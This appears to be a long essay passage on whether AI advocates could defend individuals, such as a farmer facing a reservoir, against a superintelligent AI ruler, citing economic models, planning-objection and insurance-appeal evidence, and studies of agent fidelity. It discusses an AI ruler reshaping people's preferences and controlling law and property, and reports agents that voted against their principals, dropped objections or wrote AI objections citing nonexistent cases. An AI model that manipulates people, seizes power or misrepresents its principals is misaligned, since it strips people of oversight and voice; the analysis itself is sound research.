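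Greenblatt would have advisers tell people when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, or when they might change their preferences if they thought more. This could help the farmer notice that the ruler was changing her views, but it might fail if the ruler were better at changing them than the advocate was at explaining the change.

Kulveit suggests that the law may have to protect human minds from some kinds of interference, as it protects children, though he is not sure this would work. A reader answers that liberal societies already have some such protections, often concerning addiction, and remain mostly liberal. But a superintelligent ruler would make the laws itself, and these protections would have to restrain that ruler.

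*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the original paper, offers a more hopeful reply. It argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who choose better influences and do well. This might work in a society with many sources of influence, but it would work less well if one ruler shaped everybody's preferences, because there might be nobody visibly better off to copy.

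### The case that advocates are useless

The commenter under Greenblatt's post makes three objections. The page doesn't show what credentials the commenter has, so readers have to judge the argument without them.

The first argument is about timing. The commenter pictures somebody with no AI expertise, no great intelligence and little attention to spare for an abstract battle over the future of humanity. This person faces the legal teams of major corporations and the departments of major governments, whose staff work on the problem full time. The commenter argues that these professionals will use AI better and win while the user's skill still matters, so the person will already have lost their power by the time AI is strong enough that skill doesn't matter.

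This argument works only if there is no gap between the two periods, and there might be one. A woman who loses her job to a machine still has a vote, and taking it away may be slow. If good advocates arrived in the meantime, she could use them to defend what she had left. The length of the gap depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly institutions stop responding to people, and the commenter doesn't estimate either.

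The commenter also doubts that anyone could distribute advocates safely. Some central system would have to train each AI to be loyal to its user and pay to run it for people who have no economic value. Powerful groups would see the system as the largest threat to their position and try to take it over. A government might make the reasonable-sounding demand that every advocate be loyal to the law first, and then rewrite the law to give itself complete control.

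Another participant replies that the powerful are not a single group. Even those in office have to lobby for support inside and outside their own party, and rival groups with strong models would want to change the rules in different directions. Some would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. This participant still considers corruption likely, so the reply gives a reason to expect a contest over advocates but not much evidence that their users would win.

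Finally, the commenter asks what a loyal advocate would do for a menial worker whom robots outclass completely. The worker has nothing to bargain with, and a more intelligent advocate wouldn't change that. The commenter asks sarcastically whether the AIs will organise people to march on the data centres and seize them.

I think this is the hardest objection to answer.

 It applies to Krier's bargaining bloc as well, whose members also need something to withhold.

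### If the ruler is already in power

The timing objection, that help will arrive too late to prevent people from losing power, changes most when a ruler already exists. In that case people have already lost power by assumption, and the remaining question is whether advocates can do any good afterwards.

The commenter assumes that the other side is trying to disempower people, and someone without leverage has little hope against such an opponent. But a ruler may care about the farmer and have misjudged what the village would lose. Her advocate could then change the decision by pointing out the mistake, even if it was too late for her to keep any power over the ruler.

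The objection about distribution gets stronger because the ruler would both write the laws and supply the computing power, and there might be no rival parties or companies to protect the advocates. Even a well-meaning ruler, convinced that the reservoir would save lives, might forbid advocates to spread "misleading" claims about the project. An advocate that put the law first would then have to drop a sound objection that the ruler had wrongly labelled misleading.

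People would also have even less to bargain with, because the ruler could do without everyone's labour, not just the menial worker's. Property might not help much. In his essay on economics, Kulveit observes that owning something often amounts to a row in a database run by a state or company, and that enforcement depends on the state's power and willingness to act. If the ruler controlled both the database and the police, the farmer's title to her land would hold only as long as the ruler honoured it.

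### Using power while people have it

Greenblatt's claim was about helping people use the power they still have, and he wanted representatives in place before they lost it. He also supports public demonstrations of what AI can do, partly so that people will negotiate while they have leverage. This answers the question about moves for anyone with savings, a vote or a job that still matters. But he admits that AI may advance too quickly for greater public awareness to help as much as he would like.

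*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats timing as less of a concern, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond with the help of powerful AI, whereas a takeover or coup may be irreversible by the time anyone notices. It accepts that many of the problems with overseeing the state are real, but argues that they could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

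The notes argue that humanity as a whole need not lose control, because humans will still own capital and can tax whatever AIs earn. But the notes also predict that wealth and power will become much more concentrated, perhaps in a small group of owners, executives and officials. The farmer could therefore lose all her influence even if humans collectively kept theirs.

Another reply is to build coordination tools now instead of waiting for perfect personal agents. Such tools could help people find others with the same complaint, establish the facts, work out a joint offer and check that everyone keeps to it. Many of the parts already exist, and some of these jobs don't require an agent that speaks for anyone. In the valley, households with a shared record of what each would accept might have discovered the option of moving the village together long before anybody had a superhuman negotiator.

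Kulveit is sympathetic to this, and wants progress in AI to favour coordination for much the same reason that he doubts individual representatives. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that people may lose power as their labour loses its value. In the discussion under Greenblatt's post, one of its co-authors says that governments may be very slow to try new ways of making decisions, so people should try them at scale elsewhere first and build a track record.

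Better coordination would help most while power is still spread among many groups, because a coalition can then make joining it more attractive than attacking it. An AI with an overwhelming lead would have much less reason to join, and a superintelligent ruler has such a lead almost by definition. Earlier coordination tools could still matter if people had used them to set up courts or vetoes that the ruler could not easily remove.

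### The points in dispute

The optimists and the sceptics disagree, or leave each other unanswered, on the following points:

- Whether people will have good advocates while they still have power to defend. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but uncertain, and the commenter thinks the advocates will come too late.
- Whether an advocate can tell a ruler anything it doesn't know. Krier's case relies on households knowing things that planners do not, but a superintelligent planner might find them out for itself.
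- Whether an objection is still the principal's own after a more capable mind has influenced her. Kulveit presses this point, and most proposals for advocates start from whatever people happen to want.
- How much a gap in ability matters. Brin's rivals have to be roughly equal, whereas Kulveit expects individuals to have the weaker AI and usually lose.
- Whether separate advocates can act together without also being talked into siding with the ruler. Krier expects coalitions to form almost instantly, and Kulveit expects different goals to get in the way.
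- Who can pay for and train the advocates without controlling them. Krier would involve the state, which is the institution the commenter expects to subvert them.
- What an advocate can do for someone who has nothing to withhold. Greenblatt assumes that people still have some power, and Kulveit wants a state that protects it. Under a ruler that needs nobody, something else would have to make it answer.

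## Whether an advocate tells the ruler anything it does not know

Someone could accept everything Brin and Krier say about human institutions and still think advocates pointless under a superintelligent ruler, because the ruler could write the best version of every objection itself. Before announcing the reservoir, it could draft the farmer's complaint in a thousand ways, look for evidence to support each draft, and change the plan if any of them held up. It would probably have considered and rejected a better version of her complaint before her advocate filed anything. On this view, the advocate would mostly add noise, especially since it would be on her side and might leave out facts that hurt her case, which the ruler would have to put back.

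A superintelligent ruler would resemble an inquisitorial judge. In much of continental Europe, judges or other neutral officials lead the inquiry and have a duty to look for evidence on both sides. In England and the United States, each side gathers its own evidence and the judge mostly listens. Human judges run out of time and get attached to their first theory of a case. The ruler would have far more time and, if its designers did well, would be less attached to its first theory.

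### Why two partisans may search better than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives the best-known economic argument for the other system, and Beniers, Dur and Swank's *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) restates and extends its model. In this model, a decision-maker needs people to look for evidence, but cannot prove how hard they looked or write a contract that depends on what they found. The decision-maker therefore pays them according to the final decision, which everyone can see.

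A human minister deciding about the valley might plan, for now, to build a lower dam that floods half the farms. Evidence that the cities are running short of water would justify the full dam. Evidence that the village could not survive a move would justify building no dam. The minister would keep the lower dam if neither kind of evidence turned up, or if both did, because they would cancel out.

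Suppose each search costs an investigator $1,000 and has a 60% chance of finding something. The minister hires one investigator for both searches and offers a bonus if the plan changes. An investigator who does only one search has a 60% chance of the bonus. After both searches, the plan changes only if exactly one of them succeeds, which has a 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% chance. The second search costs another $1,000 and makes the bonus less likely, so the investigator will skip it. A bonus for keeping the lower dam would be no better, because the investigator could earn it without searching at all. When each search succeeds at least half the time, no combination of bonuses for the three decisions will get one investigator to do both searches.

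Now suppose the minister hires two investigators. One earns a bonus only if the minister cancels the dam, and the other only if the minister approves the full dam. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about $4,167 is worth $1,000 on average, which just covers the cost of searching. In general, the bonus is K/[x(1 − x)], where K is the cost of a search and x is the chance that it succeeds. Both investigators search, and the minister pays $2,000 on average for a complete inquiry.

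If evidence is harder to find, one investigator will still do both searches, but this costs more. When each search has a 30% chance of success, the second raises the chance of a bonus from 30% to 42%. The bonus has to be about $8,333 to make those 12 percentage points worth $1,000, so the minister pays $3,500 on average, while two partisans would still cost $2,000.

*Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) provides some experimental support for this. People who had two conflicting tasks chose to put effort into both significantly less often than pairs of people who had one task each. A later theoretical paper, *Partisan Advocates*, also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

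Beniers and colleagues add that one investigator's early find can discourage the other. Suppose the cities' investigator finds evidence early. The farmer's investigator can then no longer get the dam cancelled and can at best bring back the lower one, so an investigator who earns a bonus only for cancellation will give up. The minister could also offer a bonus for the lower dam, but an investigator might then collect it without having done anything. They suggest letting one side search first, then offering the other side a bonus that depends on what the first one found. This is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search. In the valley, it would mean publishing the case for the reservoir before the residents' advocates start work.

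Partisans may hide what they find. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same things as the decision-maker but starts from different beliefs. The more they disagree, the more reason the adviser has to gather information, but the less of it the adviser reveals. The farmer's most committed supporter might therefore find more information than any other advocate would but share less of it.

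### What the argument implies for a ruler

Hiding evidence is less effective against a decision-maker who expects it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties who can conceal evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose the dam's engineers have tested the foundations and will not publish the results. A sophisticated decision-maker assumes the results were terrible, since engineers with good results would have published them. Engineers with mediocre results then publish too, so that no one assumes theirs were terrible.

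A decision-maker who reasons like this may not need competing advocates if it also knows what the engineers want and which facts matter. An unsophisticated or badly informed one needs help, and competition generally isn't enough. But Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can partly or wholly replace the decision-maker's own knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare.

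A superintelligent ruler is presumably sophisticated, so this result mostly supports the view that advocates are unnecessary. The argument in *Advocates* also gives little reason to have advocates if the ruler is honest, because it depends on searches that take effort and that the decision-maker cannot observe. A ruler that searched honestly and without effort could do both searches itself, and would not need a bonus to finish the second.

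But an honest ruler could still have a blind spot. It writes all thousand drafts of the farmer's complaint with the same mind that made the plan. If it thinks of the village as 4,000 separate relocations, its drafts will probably describe the village that way too. Suppose the ruler's own checks catch 95 of every 100 flaws in its plans. An advocate could be weaker than the ruler by every ordinary measure and still catch one of the other five, while an advocate running on a copy of the ruler's model might catch none.

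The farmer may also know things she has good reason to keep from the ruler. She would accept half the compensation if the village moved together, but she would be foolish to admit this to whoever sets the compensation. She could tell an advocate she trusted, which could then reveal it only as part of an offer to move everyone. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, similarly predicts that people in markets will tell trusted AI agents more about what they want, and that the agents may withhold some of it to get a better price. The paper explicitly excludes superintelligence, so applying its prediction to a ruler is an inference.

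The ruler might not need to hear from the farmer, because it could build a model of her and query that instead. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on markets full of AI agents, describes a theoretical result by Annie Liang that counts against this. If people's personalities are complex enough, meeting just two people in person beats searching through infinitely many AI representations of people, because the representations contain too many errors. Liang's result is about matching people with one another, and a superintelligent ruler's models could be much more accurate, but the ruler would still have to ask some real people to check them.

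An independent advocate could find evidence that a biased ruler never looked for. If training rewarded the ruler for finishing projects on time, for example, it might have little reason to look for evidence against its own plan, much like the investigator who stops after one search. In the model, however, somebody else hears both sides and decides. A single ruler would also be the judge, so the farmer's advocate would need some way to make it answer.

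### How good advocacy can drain an objection of information

Suppose the ruler does want help from advocates. It receives 1,000 objections, of which 200 are sound, and decides which to investigate by the strength of the case for each. Before anyone has an advocate, 90% of the sound objections come with a strong case, since people with good reasons can usually explain them. A strong case also accompanies 30% of the unsound ones. That makes 180 strong cases for sound objections and 240 for unsound ones.

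Bayes' rule gives the chance that an objection is sound once the ruler has seen a strong case for it:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

A strong case has more than doubled the ruler's estimate. Now give everyone a skilled advocate, so that strong cases accompany 98% of sound objections and 95% of unsound ones:

0.2 × 0.98 / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.196 / 0.956 ≈ 20.5%

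The ruler's estimate was already 20% before it read anything, so it learned almost nothing from the strength of the case, even though nobody lied and each advocate did its job.

The advocates still help the ruler find more sound objections. If it investigates every strong case, it now finds 196 instead of 180. The extra 16 come from people who had good reasons but couldn't put them well. To find them, the ruler has to investigate 956 cases instead of 420. A superintelligence might easily handle the 536 extra investigations, though they would overwhelm a town council.

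The example treats a strong case as a single yes-or-no signal, but a ruler can learn more by checking the claims in it. If the advocate has surveyed a neighbouring valley, the survey's accuracy doesn't depend on how well the advocate writes. Evidence also stays informative if it is easier for honest people to produce than for dishonest ones. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models legal evidence this way, with the difficulty of producing evidence depending on how a person behaved. A farmer who has grazed a meadow for thirty years can look in a drawer for the receipts, while somebody who made the story up has to forge them. If an AI could forge receipts just as easily, that difference would disappear.

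Something like the Bayes example has already happened in hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52%. It fell immediately, and it fell more among experienced employers. Employers turned to work histories, which the tool could not improve.

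*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can show their ability through written work, which AI makes easier, and through something harder to imitate, such as a supervised work trial. AI helps weaker applicants more, so a slightly better letter may no longer show greater ability. Strong applicants sometimes respond by producing much more impressive work. The employer can then still identify them, but applicants may spend so much extra effort that the outcome is worse overall than if AI had never existed. Residents with sound objections could similarly end up commissioning ever longer reports to distinguish themselves from their neighbours.

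### What happened when objecting became cheap

People in England can now buy a simple version of the farmer's advocate. Objector, launched at the end of 2025 according to RICS Land Journal, looks for grounds to object to a planning application. A newspaper report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025) says it ranks these grounds as high, medium or low impact, then writes letters, speeches for planning committees and videos to influence councillors. Out-Law News reports that if it finds valid grounds, the user can buy the full set for £45. A co-founder argues in The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that it "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a planning consultant.

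Councils have since received large volumes of objections apparently written by AI. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports that one AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands application about which one resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) notes reports of AI-written objections citing nonexistent legal cases and appeal decisions.

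The extra copies add nothing to the argument. As Longwall explains, planning officers give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do, but they still have to read and record every submission. They also find it harder to see what people are worried about. One objector accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. After ChatGPT had drafted a letter about the objector's own concerns, the objector asked whether there was anything else to add, and it suggested flood risk, heritage and community identity. Officers consult residents because residents may know things about the area that officers don't, but these suggestions didn't draw on any resident's knowledge. An advocate that goes beyond its principal's own views raises a separate problem, but here doing so also reduced what the council could learn.

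Peters reports that many councils are considering word limits in response, or asking residents to explain their complaints out loud. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, has issued *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* for the platforms themselves to read, and a council can add details of its own local plan.

Councils can also use AI to read. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a trial in which a tool trained on 15 years of Cambridge consultations summarised three of them in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. Officials disagree about how much this will help. One local government technology specialist tells Peters that costs need not rise if councils use AI agents too. The head of a body representing council lawyers says that using AI to respond doesn't necessarily work.

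A superintelligent ruler could read all 1,588 objections almost instantly, so reading them probably would not be a burden for it. Padding could still hide what residents care about, and some checks, such as measuring a river through a dry summer, take time however clever the ruler is.

Evidence from US health insurance looks much more favorable to advocates. Several companies, including Claimable and Counterforce Health, use AI to write appeals for patients whose insurers refuse to pay. Patients seem to need this help. A vendor's page, IntuitionLabs' *AI prior authorization appeals templates*, relays official figures on Medicare Advantage, a scheme in which private insurers provide public health cover mainly to older Americans. In 2024 these insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals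 succeeded at least in part.

That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals, 380,000 successes and about 3.6 million unchallenged refusals. People with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate would fall if everybody did. But if just one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, appeals could have corrected another 360,000 or so. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* says that patients appeal so rarely partly because they struggle to understand their coverage documents, the kind of problem an advocate could solve.

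The figures for other insurance plans are less encouraging. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that fewer than 1% of patients appeal, and that insurers uphold their original decision more than half the time. None of these figures separates AI-written appeals from the rest, so they show that there is room for advocates but don't measure how well current ones perform.

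Thousands of planning objections concern one decision, so the council learns nothing new from the hundredth copy of an argument. Each insurance appeal concerns a different patient and a different refusal. In the valley, if 4,000 advocates all attacked the reservoir, most of them would repeat one another, but they could uncover 4,000 separate mistakes if each one checked whether the ruler had valued its principal's house correctly.

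Insurers also have AI, and may use it to avoid appeals. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could search past claims for expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal, or unlikely to live long enough to finish an appeal. A ruler deciding which valley to flood could likewise choose the one whose residents had never complained. This strategy works only if some people predictably stay silent, so it would gain the ruler nothing if everyone had an advocate that objected automatically. Advocates could therefore protect quiet people even if they told the ruler nothing it didn't know.

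A simulation in the Strange Loop Canon essay shows how badly things could go if everyone had an advocate. In it, customers' AI agents send requests to service providers, who need computing power to answer them. When every customer has an agent, providers receive five times as many requests, and the share they answer falls from 48% to 2%. For every 48 requests they used to answer, they now answer 10. The net benefit to everyone in the market falls by 88%.

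The simulation is of a toy market with limited providers, and it can't establish what would happen to a ruler with vastly more computing power. But it shows that an agent can be worth having for each person and still leave everyone worse off. Adding prices to the simulation recovered most of the loss, because customers then had to show how much they wanted an answer.

### Whom the remedies would silence

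Charging people to object would be the most direct way to copy that result. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may charge for each post so that agents don't flood them. But how much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as how much they care. A $100 fee might stop a poor farmer from defending her home but not deter a landowner with a minor complaint about the access road.

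A refundable deposit is somewhat fairer. Suppose everyone who objects puts down $500 and gets it back if the objection is sound. A resident who is 90% sure of her case expects to lose $50, and one who is 10% sure expects to lose $450, so the deposit discourages bad objections much more than good ones. It still silences anybody who doesn't have $500. It also depends on who decides which objections are sound. If a biased ruler decides, people lose their deposits for disagreeing with it.

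The ruler could instead give everyone the same number of free objections a year. This would treat rich and poor alike, but people affected by many decisions could run out of objections. The farmer might use hers on the rainfall study, the access road and the first compensation offer, and have none left when the ruler announced where the graves would go.

Identity checks address a different abuse, which is objecting under invented names. Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, describes a property company's chief executive who used AI to write objections to a London nightclub from invented neighbours. He pleaded guilty, received a conditional discharge and had to pay little more than £100. An identity check would have stopped him, but not the Midlands resident who sent 500 emails, because that resident was real.

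Identity checks could silence people who are afraid of the ruler, since it would have a list of everyone who had complained. Shahidi and colleagues say that systems that prove someone is a unique human, for instance by scanning an iris, can preserve privacy. Residents could then object without giving their names. But the valley has only 4,000 people, and a ruler that knew them well could probably guess who wrote most of the letters. Anyone who refused the scan would also be unable to object.

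Asking for evidence that AI cannot easily produce would make objections more informative, much as the work trial does in Vaccari's model. Councils could get roughly this kind of evidence by asking residents to explain themselves aloud. But the Local Government Ombudsman, who handles complaints about English councils, tells Peters that AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to put their concerns into words. Many of them would struggle again at an oral hearing. Word limits do less harm to nervous speakers, but they make it harder to present a complicated case, such as an error that runs through forty pages of demand forecasts.

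Another approach is to make people answerable for what their AI writes. Since September 2024, the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, has asked people to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the accuracy of the result. Longwall wants to extend this to all planning applications. Doing so might well reduce invented legal cases. But a farmer who cannot follow her advocate's hydrology would have to either vouch for it anyway or leave it out, and a cautious person would leave it out.

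Pooling objections seems the most promising remedy for a dispute like the one over the reservoir. Residents' advocates would combine them into one document that gives each argument once and records how many people support it. The ruler would lose very little, since it has no use for a hundred copies of the same argument.

People with unusual objections are at risk, because whoever combines the documents may drop a reason that only a few residents give. Polling would have the same weakness. Longwall suggests asking a representative group of residents, which would show general opinion more accurately than letters from whoever chose to write. But if ten of the valley's 4,000 residents know about an old mine under the proposed dam, and the ruler polls 200 people at random, there is about a 60% chance that the poll will miss all ten. The mine would matter more than anything the poll found, so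 a pooled objection should keep every distinct reason, even if only one person gives it.

It also matters who pools the objections. The Cambridge tool worked for the planning authority, which is reasonable when councillors, journalists and courts can compare the summary with the original letters. A ruler that summarised objections to its own plans would be choosing which of them to answer. The residents' advocates could write the summary instead and let anyone who disagreed attach a separate statement. The farmer might sign the shared case about the scattered village and add a page about the graves.

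## Whether the advocate says what the person objects to

The farmer's page about the graves will help her only if it expresses her own objection. Her advocate wrote it after a few conversations with her, and may have misunderstood her or argued for something slightly different from what she meant. An advocate's fidelity is how closely its words and actions match its principal's views, including how strongly the principal holds them. Fidelity is hard to test, partly because people often don't work out what they think until somebody asks.

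### What the advocate has to know

The advocate has to state the person's actual objection. The farmer objects to scattering the village, so a complaint about the cost of dams would miss her point even if its figures were accurate.

It also has to know how much she minds each thing. She may be mildly annoyed about the access road but unable to bear losing the graves. If her advocate presses both complaints equally hard, a ruler that wants to help her can't tell which to deal with first.

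To bargain for a person, an advocate also needs to know how much each of her objections matters to her. Suppose the ruler offers to reroute the road and raise the compensation if the advocate stops contesting the graves. An advocate that knows only that she disagrees with the ruler on all three points might count two gains against one loss and accept. But she might value the graves above anything the ruler could offer, in which case the advocate should refuse any deal that gives them up.

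A list of her yes and no answers would reveal very little about her objection except its content. Most experiments so far have tested agents against such lists.

### Thirty students and their agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class in which thirty undergraduates each trained an agent to vote for them. The students had earlier voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, which are motions put to a company's investors. Nobody told them their votes would later serve as a test.

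In class, each student talked to an agent about how they would vote and why. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, without any retraining. Software saved what each student said and included it in the agent's instructions whenever the agent voted.

The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. Two agents got all ten right.

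One of the two students with a perfect score began by writing a paragraph about the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to topics the paragraph already covered. She asked it for ten rapid-fire questions that it expected her to find very hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions before telling the agent to ask about his values and push back on his replies. From time to time it summarised what it was learning, and he corrected or confirmed the summaries.

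Among the other students, one gave the agent five long answers, each with rules and exceptions to apply to similar cases. Another had the agent read the newsletters she followed and write her a "constitution" based on them. A third asked the agent what it had assumed about him. It told him that he wanted companies to be transparent but did not want to restrict them. He had never said this, but he recognised it as right.

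Hall and colleagues put the chance of two perfect scores from coin-flipping agents at roughly 1 in 4,600. For thirty agents, the chance is closer to 1 in 2,500, but coin-flipping is a poor comparison. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, two or more perfect scores would occur in about one class in forty. So some agents were probably better than others, but this might be because their students had more predictable opinions. The class also picked out the two successful methods after seeing the scores, and we can't tell from one run whether either would work again.

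Even 50% is a low bar. If most of the class voted the same way on a proposal, an agent that knew nothing about its student could exceed that by voting with the majority. Hall and colleagues call the average "hardly impressive" and want to repeat the test.

### When the agents met one another

The following week, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature, where they voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements or trade tokens for votes. Software enforced every deal. Students could read their agents' reasoning but couldn't overrule them.

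One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens it received on the other two. The student thought he would have wanted this from a strategic legislator, though it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she hadn't given it enough personality to defend her position under social pressure. Many agents also wasted tokens bribing others who already agreed with them.

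Hall and colleagues conclude that an agent has to know what its principal would fight for, what she would trade away, and what she would never give up. Almost none of their agents had this information. The tokens were also worthless outside the game, and the class ran it only once, so it is unclear which features caused the failures. A more capable model might well have done better.

Agents in other experiments have also agreed too easily. Before Anthis and colleagues had agents divide a budget, they ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote rules for groups of AI agents acting together. Every discussion stopped at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. They switched to budgets partly to force disagreement. They also cite a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they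 debated.

This is a worse problem for an objector than for an ordinary voter, because the farmer's advocate will meet opposition as soon as it files, while a voter's agent may never meet any. These agents failed because they didn't hold their positions firmly enough, which can happen without any disloyalty.

### Predicting what a person thinks

Larger studies mostly test whether a model can predict a person's views from information about them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports one that Gudiño-Rosero ran with Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age,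 education and political orientation.

The best model was right 77% of the time, and the next best about 70%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a simple rule that left-wing people choose Lula's policies and right-wing people choose Bolsonaro's. They also did reasonably well when both policies came from the same candidate, so the rule could not predict a choice.

These models were from 2023 and 2024 and had never interviewed the people they were predicting, so an advocate today might do much better. But at 77% accuracy, an advocate that made ten decisions a week without checking with the person it represents would get two or three wrong.

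Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tested whether models could write a person's objections. They used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, read an AI mediator's draft of a consensus statement, and criticised the draft. The mediator then revised it. The researchers trained models to write these criticisms and tested them on people whose data they had left out of the training.

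One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller of the two trained models, writing on this person's behalf, agreed with the draft and praised its nuance but left out the warning. The larger model also agreed but kept the warning. An advocate that left out objections as the smaller model did would present an objector as a supporter.

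When the researchers replaced everyone's criticisms with the trained models' versions, the final statements scored about as highly on average as before. The scores came from another model that predicts how much people would agree with a statement, so they do not show that the participants would have endorsed their representatives. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation and say they built the representatives for simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

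They also define a good representative as one that leads to equivalent outcomes, which seems the wrong standard for dissent. Their mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. If it would have ignored the farmer's objection anyway, a representative that dropped the objection would produce the same outcome as one that pressed it, so both would count as faithful if judged only by outcomes with that mediator. The farmer would presumably disagree, and her objection might have mattered to a different mediator or to an appeal court.

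### People with unusual views

A model can be accurate on average and still make the errors that matter most for dissent. Suppose 3,600 of the valley's 4,000 residents would accept an offer and 400 would refuse it. A model that predicted everyone would accept would be right 90% of the time but wrong about all 400 people who would refuse.

Models seem to make errors of this sort. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how thousands of Americans had voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the Democratic share among men almost 11 points too low and the gap between men and women at about three times its real size.

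An accuracy of 85% leaves 15 errors in every 100 men. If these split evenly between the parties, the group's total barely changes. But if the model misclassifies 13 Democrats as Republicans and 2 Republicans as Democrats, the Democratic share comes out 11 points too low. The errors are mostly men who don't vote the way the model predicts men will.

When the model knew only someone's gender, race or education, it gave the same answer every time and assigned everyone in a group to one candidate. Fuller profiles reduced the stereotyping but didn't eliminate it. Asking the same question several times didn't help, because Claude repeated its mistakes.

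An instruction to be fair could increase a model's error. Qi and colleagues told the models not to under-represent the voting preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community. Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 then rose from about 12 points to 26. That group had only 89 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the instruction does encourage the model to treat members of a community as if they all agreed. Leaving gender out of the profiles helped, but leaving race out increased the average error across racial groups.

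Other researchers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer as particular people would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins tend to be more accurate for people with moderate political views, more education and higher incomes, even though they drew on extensive data about each person. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) looked at trust in the healthcare system. The twins' answers clustered more tightly than people's did, and language models struggled to reproduce extreme distrust. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds that models playing members of a social group tend to give the group's most typical opinion, so that minority views are "ignored or completely erased".

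Holding a minority view is different from belonging to a demographic minority. Both models that Qi and colleagues tested estimated the Democratic share among Black voters in 2020 to within a point. In Brazil, all six models were less accurate for centrists and conservatives than for liberals, so extreme opinions aren't always the hardest to predict. But most of this evidence suggests that models are less accurate for people with unusual views, who are the most likely to need an advocate.

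A natural remedy is to rely on what a person has said and ignore what people like her usually think. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach by training political agents on individuals' own survey answers, but the agents' quality still varied systematically across the political spectrum. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on twins built from survey data, cites research that offers an explanation: twins tend to slide back towards the opinions their underlying model started with.

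A principal can correct an advocate that interviews her, unlike one that predicts her views from survey data. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. This is encouraging, though the interviews were short and many people may not have had firm views on an AI safety budget. One participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents cooperated less were also more favourable to being represented, relative to taking part themselves.

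### Whether to follow her opinion or her interests

The farmer may have no opinion on something her advocate has to decide. In 1774, the politician Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He wanted to be a trustee rather than a delegate.

Hall and colleagues think AI representatives face the same choice, because most people don't know what they believe on most issues. An agent then has to interpret its principal's values without replacing them with its own. Some of the students found that Claude had put into words a principle they really held. At other times they felt they were letting Claude think for them.

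Burke's argument is weaker for an advocate under a superintelligent ruler. The ruler already claims to know what is good for the farmer. If her advocate did the same, two AIs would be judging her interests and neither would be speaking for her. Bristol's voters could also remove Burke at the next election, but the farmer might not notice that her advocate had started acting on its own judgement.

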